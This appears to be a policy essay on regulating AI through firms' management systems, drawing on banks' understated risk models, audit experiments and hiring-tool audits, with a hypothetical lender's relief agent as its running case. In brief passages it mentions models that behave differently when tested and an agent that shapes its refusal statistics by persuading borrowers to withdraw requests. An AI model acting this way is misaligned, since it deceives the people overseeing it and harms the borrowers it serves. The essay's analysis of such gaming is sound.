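Coglianese and Crum apply management-based regulation to AI. Politicians often call for "guardrails", meaning fixed limits on what developers and users may do. Coglianese and Crum prefer "leashes", which let an AI system move around while a person holds the other end. They argue mainly that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for a regulator to know in advance where the guardrails should go. For example, a regulator might try to prevent discrimination by banning race as a variable. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban could stop a developer from checking whether it does.

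Under the leash approach, a firm would have to document what its AI is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could harm, test it, monitor it and correct it. Regulators or outside auditors could examine the plans and the data. The strictness of these duties would depend on the possible harm and on past performance. If a type of model was known to leak private information, for instance, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or require the firm to get its plan approved.

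The workplace record supports part of this argument. The results for pollution and food suggest that requiring firms to manage their risks can reduce harm, and the study of certified workplaces is consistent with that. VPP also supports the warning that somebody has to keep supervising the firms. OSHA had sensible conditions for staying in the programme, but for years its national office didn't check whether the regions were applying them.

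The record gives less support to the idea that human oversight will be good enough. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her, and the human driver meant to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked the company for more testing at night. That is possible, but the car already had a human supervisor, and she wasn't paying attention. Like the mines, the company needed more than a procedure assigning someone to watch.

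The record also does not show that management-based regulation is the only practical option, though Coglianese and Crum think it often will be. Their argument is strongest for general-purpose models with countless uses. They accept that a regulator can set performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as braking a car. The lender's agent is closer to a braking system than to a general-purpose chatbot. Deciding whether a borrower meets a written hardship policy is difficult, but outsiders can decide a sample of cases again and count the agent's mistakes. The FCA could both require the lender to have a management system and set a limit on its wrongful refusals.

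Coglianese and Crum also don't propose giving a well-governed firm more latitude than its competitors. They would tighten oversight when a system is dangerous or has a bad record, and most of their evidence concerns duties that apply to every firm in an industry. In the lender's case, this favours requiring everyone who runs such an agent to sample refusals regularly. If the FCA then relaxed other requirements for the lenders with the fewest mistakes, it would at least be comparing firms that all had to look for mistakes.

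## The record in finance

Banking regulators have offered a far more valuable reward than exemption from routine inspections. Since 2007, a large bank that satisfies its supervisor about its risk management has been able to use its own risk estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold. Banks profited from this latitude and could profit more by understating their risks, so banking is a harder test of the third premise, that better governance means less harm.

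### How a bank earns the right to use its own estimates

Capital is the money a bank has from its shareholders rather than from borrowing. A bank that has lent €100 and has €8 of capital can lose €8 before its depositors' money is at risk. Shareholders tend to prefer less capital because they then earn the same profit on a smaller stake, while deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the cost of a failure to other people.

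Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and required the same capital for every loan in a category. For most corporate loans this was 8% of the amount lent. A bank could raise its returns by lending to the riskiest companies in a category, because those loans paid more interest but required no more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to remove that incentive. Banks could keep a standard approach much like the old one or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which capital depends on the bank's own estimates of risk.

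*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German banks earned this permission. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in its data applied, because the approach required an expensive risk management system. An applicant had to show that it had used its models internally for at least three years and that they were suitable for measuring and managing risk. Supervisors examined the models and approved them for one loan portfolio at a time, and the bank then had to validate them every year. Regulators also set the formula so that the new approach would require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. This is close to the proposal for AI deployers, except that the regulators relaxed capital requirements.

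In the simpler version, the bank estimates only the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted loan. For an unsecured loan of €1 million, the figures that Behn and colleagues give work out as follows:

| Default probability the bank reports | Risk weight | Capital required |
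|---|---|---|
| Any (standard approach) | 100% | €80,000 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €60,900 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €58,500 |
| 0.38% | 65% | €51,900 |

A bank that believes the probability of default is 0.54% but reports 0.38% saves €9,000 of capital on this loan, or €90 million on €10 billion of similar loans. A supervisor would struggle to catch the understatement. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the bank would predict about four defaults a year when it should expect five or six, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

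### What German banks reported

Supervisors approved one portfolio at a time, so the capital a bank needed could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues used this to test the estimates. Among corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, they looked for companies borrowing from two of the 45 banks at once, where one bank's loan had moved to the new approach and the other's had not yet moved. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the bank whose loan had moved could save capital with a low estimate.

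That bank reported a probability 22% to 29% lower. Correcting the difference would have raised the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The loans with the lower estimates were no safer. For loans under the new approach, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8%, but 2.1% to 3.0% defaulted each year. For loans still under the standard approach, the same banks estimated 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as less risky, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

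Underestimation was greatest among the loans with the lowest reported risk, where a slightly lower estimate saves the most capital:

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 at the reported rate | Capital per €100 at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
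| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that if the formula had used actual default rates, these banks would have had to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

The banks seem to have understated risk subtly. Their default estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach; supervisors would have noticed a drop. The problem was mostly in new loans. Banks underestimated 2009 default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

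Some of this may be unintentional. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win the loan, so its portfolio accumulates overly optimistic estimates. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Whatever the motive, the banks ended up with less protection against losses than the regulators had intended.

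### Different estimates for the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a related pattern in the United States. They studied 15 very large banks and 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate of the default probability with the median estimate of the banks that shared the loan.

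One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, while another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A bank with a main capital ratio one percentage point lower had an estimated default probability about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted size by about a third.

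The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at other times, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect a greater comfort with risk among banks with little capital. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. The study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with later defaults, so it can't show which estimates were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet determine their capital.

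Plosser and Santos note that banks faced no specified penalty if their loan models performed badly. Regulators do have such a penalty for trading models, whose forecasts they can compare with the next day's results.

### Trading risk and a penalty that was too small

A bank measures the risk of its trading with a figure called value at risk. If it reports a daily value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Regulators call a day with a bigger loss an exception. The bank's capital requirement is its value at risk over ten days times a multiplier, which rises with the number of exceptions in the past year. A presentation by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, gives the scale:

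| Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | Green |
| 5 | 3.40 | Yellow |
| 6 | 3.50 | Yellow |
| 7 | 3.65 | Yellow |
| 8 | 3.75 | Yellow |
| 9 | 3.85 | Yellow |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | Red |

Here the regulator withdraws latitude in small, automatic steps, much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. But the steps may be too small to deter serious under-reporting. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $100 million. If it reports that figure and stays in the green zone, it needs 3 × 100 = $300 million of capital. If it reports $75 million and ends up in the red zone, it needs 4 × 75 = $300 million. A bank that leaves out more than a quarter of its risk therefore needs less capital than an honest one, even at the highest multiplier. The under-reporting bank also saves capital immediately, while the exceptions take time to accumulate. A supervisor can, however,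 impose other sanctions, such as withdrawing permission to use the model.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

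Market turmoil accounts for some of that rise, since models based on calm years will underestimate a crisis. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the usual number. The relationship was stronger when the financial system was under stress.

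Banks that had just crossed from the green zone into the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below the boundary. Begley and colleagues explain that crossing it brings fixed compliance costs as well as a higher multiplier, and a bank that has paid those costs has less to lose from further exceptions. A regulator that withdraws latitude in steps therefore has to make sure the firm loses something substantial at every step, not just the first.

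If the FCA let the lender's agent work alone as long as the lender reported few wrongful refusals, the reports might be accurate in good years. They would probably be least reliable when the lender was short of money, which is also when it would have the most reason to refuse borrowers relief.

### A floor under modelled capital

In 2017, the international committee behind the Basel agreements set a limit on how much capital a bank can save with its own models. When the limit, called the output floor, is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give:

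required capital = 8% × the larger of (modelled total) and (0.725 × standard total)

If all the bank's loans were like the one in the first table, it would have to hold at least 0.725 × €80,000 = €58,000 of capital for each. Reporting a default probability below about 0.48% would not reduce this requirement further. The floor would have made the most difference to the German loans with the lowest reported risk. At the reported default rates, banks needed €1.90 of capital per €100 of these loans. A bank with only such loans would have needed €5.80 under the floor, close to the €6.10 that actual default rates implied.

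The floor limits the damage from under-reporting without anyone having to detect it. The disadvantage is that an honest bank with very safe borrowers must also hold €5.80, so it has some reason to replace them with riskier ones that pay more interest. (In practice the floor applies to a bank's total, so low estimates for one group of loans can still offset high ones elsewhere.)

The regulator could limit an AI agent's autonomy in the same way. It might let a well-governed lender have employees review fewer of the agent's refusals, but never fewer than one in ten, however good the lender's evidence looked.

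Jurisdictions have treated the floor differently:

| | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions after that. |
| UK | Due to start in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030. |
| US | No such floor. Regulators propose to stop using banks' own models for lending. |

The largest American banks have had to calculate their capital using both standardised methods and their own models, then meet the stricter requirement, so they gained little from having good models. A 2023 proposal would have added a 72.5% floor for the calculations that still used models. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that regulators dropped it when they issued a new proposal in March 2026. Under the new proposal, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would use a single set of standardised methods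 instead of their own models (Orrick, 2026). An analysis on Mondaq says this change would apply to lending and operational risk, but banks could still use internal models for trading, without a floor. It adds that other countries might relax their own rules in response. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

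Removing earned latitude doesn't necessarily make regulation stricter overall. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, the new proposal would require the largest banks to hold 1.6% more capital, but together with other recent rules it would reduce required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

### The American programme for investment banks

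The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried a voluntary version of this exchange. From 2004, a large investment bank could use its own models to calculate the capital of its brokerage business if its parent company let the SEC supervise the whole group and examine its risk controls. The five big independent investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, all joined. They also joined because the EU was about to require group-wide supervision of foreign firms, which the programme provided.

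By late September 2008 none of the five was still an independent investment bank under the SEC. Bear Stearns and Lehman had collapsed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

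The same month, the SEC's inspector general published a review of the agency's supervision of Bear Stearns. It found that the SEC had approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before completing its inspections of them. SEC staff later noticed that Bear Stearns had concentrated heavily on mortgage securities, borrowed a great deal and managed its mortgage risk poorly, but they did little to make the firm change. Bear Stearns met its capital requirements until it collapsed.

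The programme probably did not abolish a cap on these banks' borrowing, though critics often say it did. The old rule covered their brokerage businesses and not the whole groups, and several of the groups had been about as highly leveraged in the late 1990s. A stronger criticism is that the SEC gave the banks latitude in return for information about their risks and then hardly used the information. The banks could also leave the programme, which left the SEC with little to threaten them with, so the first premise, credible escalation, failed as well.

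### Principles-based supervision in Britain

Before the crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on broad principles, such as a duty to have adequate risk management systems. It expected each firm's senior managers to work out how to meet them. (The FCA, one of its successors, also prefers general principles to detailed rules in its policy on AI.)

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of advanced AI developers, too, start mostly with principles. Because principles cost more to enforce than specific rules, the paper also recommends that regulators and third parties supervise developers closely and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise.

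The case of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, shows what can happen when a regulator doesn't supervise a firm closely. The FSA assessed the bank in early 2006 and scheduled the next full assessment for three years later. In June 2007 it gave Northern Rock permission to use its own models under Basel II. Northern Rock expected to need less capital as a result, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. By September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

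The run happened because Northern Rock depended on short-term funding from financial markets and that funding dried up, not because its loans were poor. So the FSA had approved the bank's methods for measuring one risk and then allowed it more freedom while it was exposed to another. A regulator could make the same mistake with the lender's agent if, for example, it approved excellent controls against discrimination but overlooked the chance that a model update would make the agent refuse everybody.

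In 2008, the legal scholar Julia Black pointed out that principles-based regulation can build trust between a regulator and firms, but it can't work at all without that trust. The regulator has to trust managers to follow the purpose of a principle rather than its narrowest reading, and managers have to trust the regulator not to punish them later for a reasonable interpretation.

After the crisis, Black argued that the principles themselves were not the main failure. Alongside them, the FSA had relied heavily on firms' own management and controls, and it had supervised too little to find out whether these were reliable. Regulators and banks also shared many mistaken beliefs about risk, so a supervisor who looked closely at a bank's models might still have found them convincing. This is worrying for AI agents, which neither lenders nor regulators understand well, because more inspections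 would not help if the inspectors shared the lender's assumptions.

In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, blamed people more than trust or shared beliefs, saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

### "Well managed" banks and Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors also grade management directly. Under their CAMELS system, examiners rate each bank on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve rates the largest banking groups separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

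These grades affect what a bank may do. A banking group that is "well capitalised" and "well managed" can run businesses such as securities underwriting and insurance. It also gets faster decisions on some applications. Small banks with good ratings can go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. A group that loses its "well managed" status needs the Federal Reserve's permission for many kinds of expansion and may eventually have to give up some of its businesses. This is the closest example in finance of giving a firm more freedom because an official thinks its managers are good.

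Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, blamed the bank's directors and managers first but also criticized the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. They kept giving the bank satisfactory ratings while its assets tripled in about two years. When they found problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

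In 2022 the bank's own model showed that rising rates could hurt it by more than its internal limit allowed. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. The supervisors' files recorded an example of the behaviour that the German and American studies infer from statistics.

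The Federal Reserve finally downgraded governance and controls at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company to "Deficient-1" in August 2022, about seven months before the failure. Under the rules at the time, that one grade ended the company's "well managed" status. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed the rules so that a large group loses the status only if it gets two Deficient-1 grades or one "Deficient-2", the lowest grade. The company had passed on capital and liquidity in August 2022, so it would have kept the status under the new rules.

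Supporters of the change argue that the old system let a single weakness, often in governance and controls, outweigh strong capital and liquidity. Many large banks were financially sound but not "well managed", which made the label less informative. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024. At least some of that increase must come from the new definition rather than better management.

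The federal agencies have also proposed to reshape CAMELS. Campbell (2026) writes in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* that this proposal, combined with other changes, could transform how banks and supervisors work together. A regulator tying AI latitude to a governance rating would have to expect similar revisions. A lender's AI agent could gain autonomy because a new administration had changed the standard for a passing rating.

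### The defence of internal models

The strongest evidence for the banks' models comes from the same German study. Behn and colleagues found that the models supervisors had approved ranked borrowers' risk of default more accurately than those still awaiting approval, so the reviews did favour better models. The estimates were too low overall, but a bank with a good ranking can still avoid its worst borrowers and charge the others sensible rates. The banks that adopted the new approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, especially to companies they rated as safe. That may have benefited borrowers, but Behn and colleagues don't weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of banks holding less capital.

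Defenders can also point out that the alternative was hardly safe from manipulation. Banks had already exploited Basel I's flat requirements by choosing riskier loans within each category. A more recent example comes from the accounting treatment of bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, a bank could avoid showing a fall in a bond's price by classifying the bond as one it intended to hold until it matured. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* found that banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities, which reduced the effect of rising rates on their reported capital, while hedging very little of the actual risk. (*Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) also found that the most vulnerable banks reduced the hedges they had.)

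Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026), in *Underwater*, found that banks systematically avoided selling bonds at a loss, especially if they could leave unrealised losses out of their regulatory capital. A presentation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2025) attributes about half of this reluctance to banks managing their regulatory capital. Banks could use these tactics without an approved risk model.

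However, manipulation of a simple rule is easier to see. Researchers could add up the reclassified bonds from banks' reports and filings, but German supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time. Each model had too few defaults to prove much, and the supervisors couldn't see the interest rates that might have revealed the manipulation. Behn and colleagues also found that reported risk and actual losses diverged more under the advanced version of the approach, in which banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. They conclude that simpler rules with less discretion could work better.

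The banks reported low risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold, but the interest rates they charged, on which their income depended, reflected higher risk. A regulator could also look for a similar contradiction at the lender. If the lender reported that its agent hardly ever wrongly refused relief, but had set aside a large sum to compensate borrowers, the FCA would have reason to doubt the report before letting the agent decide alone.

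## How firms game signs of good governance

Supervisors could at least compare the banks' understated estimates with the defaults that followed. Governance produces no such figure. An official who decides whether the lender deserves latitude mostly sees signals such as policies and certificates, and the fourth premise is that she can tell from these whether the lender really governs its agent. A badly run lender has four main ways to mislead her:

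1. Paper policies: the lender adopts a policy that doesn't affect its operations. It might promise to re-decide 50 refusals a week and give nobody the time to do it.
2. A lenient assessor: the lender hires an auditor known for passing everyone.
3. Shaping what is measured: the lender reports a low refusal rate, which its agent achieves by persuading borrowers to withdraw their requests.
4. Withholding bad news: the lender reports its good months and leaves out the weekend when the agent refused everybody.

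Some of this can happen without dishonesty, as when a compliance team writes a policy in good faith and never learns that the relief desk ignores it.

### Why signals weaken once they earn latitude

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and it also applies to signs of good governance.

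Suppose 30 of 100 lenders are well run. Before the FCA offers any latitude, 27 of those 30 have a written AI policy, and so do 7 of the 70 badly run ones, so 79% of lenders with a policy are well run. The FCA notices this and starts giving latitude to lenders with a policy. Now all 30 well-run lenders have one, but so do 63 of the 70 badly run ones. Only 32% of lenders with a policy are now well run, slightly more than the 30% the FCA could expect if it picked lenders at random.

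Some signals survive this pressure. Michael Spence, another economist, explained in 1973 how education could tell employers something about applicants even if it taught them nothing, provided that less able people found it costlier to obtain. The same condition for latitude is:

cost of the signal to a well-run firm < value of latitude < cost of the signal to a badly run firm

A signal of good governance should cost badly run firms more than well-run ones. A certificate that costs every lender £50,000 screens out small lenders rather than careless ones. Suppose instead that a lender offers to let outsiders re-decide 1,000 of its refusals and to pay £1,000 to each borrower it wronged. The review costs £20,000. A well-run lender that wrongly refused 1% of these borrowers would pay another £10,000, while a badly run one that wrongly refused 10% would pay another £100,000.

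| Signal | Cost to the well-run lender | Cost to the badly run lender |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Certificate without any testing | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Offer of review and compensation | £30,000 | £120,000 |

If latitude is worth £60,000, both lenders will write the policy and buy the certificate, but only the well-run lender will make the offer. The FCA therefore learns something before anyone opens a file. If latitude is worth £200,000, both will make the offer, and the FCA has to wait for the results of the review. This is awkward for the proposal, because a reward large enough to make lenders monitor their agents may also be large enough to make faking worthwhile. (The badly run lender could also cut its costs by improving its agent, which is what the FCA wants.)

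### Policies that change nothing

Britain's Online Safety Act requires online platforms to assess the risks to users from illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, collected 104 records of these assessments in 2025, and its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports "notable issues". In 69 of the records, the provider had not named the person responsible for the assessment. *Lessons in online safety*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that providers gave too little evidence for their risk ratings, especially low ones, and didn't explain well how they knew that their safety measures worked. *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), by the campaign group the Molly Rose Foundation, points out that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

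An assessment that nobody is responsible for probably has little influence on how a platform operates. Still, the omissions are weak evidence of gaming, because this was the first year of the duty and the providers had no latitude to gain from a good record. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's findings to support a different explanation, that firms hesitate to design safeguards when they don't know what will work or what their regulator expects.

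Ofcom has since told providers to confirm who is responsible. In April 2026 it sent more than 40 services legally binding notices for over 70 new assessments, as it announced in *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Nearly all the new records will probably contain a name. But a provider can add a name in a minute, so including one will be weaker evidence of good governance than omitting one was of bad governance. Ofcom also wants evidence that a control works, which is harder to produce without having the control.

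Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when firms follow through on commitments to police themselves. It studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such commitments. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to do so.

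The finding about surveillance is a further reason not to reward good governance with fewer inspections. The finding about threats is harder to apply, because a lender that commits itself to get latitude is responding to a reward, which may or may not undermine its motives as a threat seems to. The finding about poor compliers is a reason to ask a lender with a bad record for results as well as plans.

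AI agents create another way for a firm's practice to diverge from its policy. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes financial firms that introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax its confirmation requirements. The agent ends up with the authority of a high-risk system, though nobody decided it should, while the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot under an original policy that may still look excellent.

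As a possible remedy, the same paper proposes writing the policy as software that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Its prototype blocks anything the policy doesn't explicitly permit and records which version of the policy was in force. An inspector could use that record to check whether the policy the lender showed her was in force when the agent refused a borrower. However, the prototype's log is not tamper-evident, and nobody has tested whether the method reduces harm.

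### Lenient assessors

The best evidence on lenient assessors comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

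Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
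- Engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", in which they repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

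| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The auditors under the old system seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. The difference was therefore due mainly to the incentives rather than the kind of auditor.

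The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extreme plants account for part of this drop. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

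Honest reports probably had this effect because plant owners had reason to fear them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest audit of the lender would achieve much less if the FCA never acted on bad results.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

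For AI, the FCA could collect a fee from each lender that wants latitude, assign the assessors itself and have a second team re-decide a fifth of their cases. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat in that a case file doesn't change between reviews, as a plant's emissions do. But it would be harder to judge the assessors fairly, because two honest people can disagree about whether a borrower qualifies for relief. The FCA would first have to find out how often they do, or it would punish assessors for reasonable judgements.

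The auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters during the visit and switch them off afterwards. Assessors of AI face a similar problem even with an honest lender, because some models behave differently when they are being tested.

### What AI certificates check

An obvious ready-made signal for a regulator is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that covers an organisation's system for managing AI. Auditors check that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. They don't certify that any particular AI system makes good decisions. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a lender could get one for how it manages its marketing chatbot and display it beside its relief agent.

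AIUC-1, the certification standard for agents, is closer to what the FCA would want to know because it calls for tests of the agent itself. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025. The standard sets out what firms' controls must achieve, but *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* notes that it doesn't specify how. This gives firms room to find better methods, but it also makes the certificate's value depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

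For both certificates, the firm that wants one pays for the audit, as in Gujarat's old system. Credit ratings work this way too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. AIUC-1 may have a partial safeguard, because its founder also offers insurance for agents. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to dislike lenient audits, but also a reason to sell policies.

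No published study appears to link either certificate to fewer harms. Both are new, and nobody has collected comparable records of harm from certified and uncertified deployers. The closest evidence is the study of the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001, which linked certification to fewer injuries even though workplaces had paid for their own certificates, so certificates obtained this way can be informative. But OHSAS 18001 didn't exempt a workplace from inspection, so a badly run firm had less reason to look for an easy auditor. If the FCA gave latitude to every lender with an AI certificate, badly run lenders would have more reason to look for one. The FCA could reduce this risk by accepting only certificates that cover the agent in question, and by re-deciding a sample of the agent's cases itself.

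### Shaping what is measured

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The main measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that an employer has no legal duty to act on a bad result.

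Employers can avoid measurement altogether, because they decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools or may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

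The published results look good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

Employers and auditors also have a lot of freedom over what goes into the audit, because the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur discuss in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and examined all 116 audits they could find. Many of the audits combined data in unclear ways, used test data instead of the employer's own applicants, or left out people whose sex or race the employer didn't know.

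Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 100 people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and 25 of them advanced. The audit would still report a ratio of 0.8. But if all 100 were women, only 65 of 200 women advanced, and the true ratio is 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, the ratios for many tools that appeared acceptable could fall below 0.8.

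The city has not been good at spotting such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

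The law had some effect even without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools. But these employers were presumably cautious, and their tools may not have been the worst.

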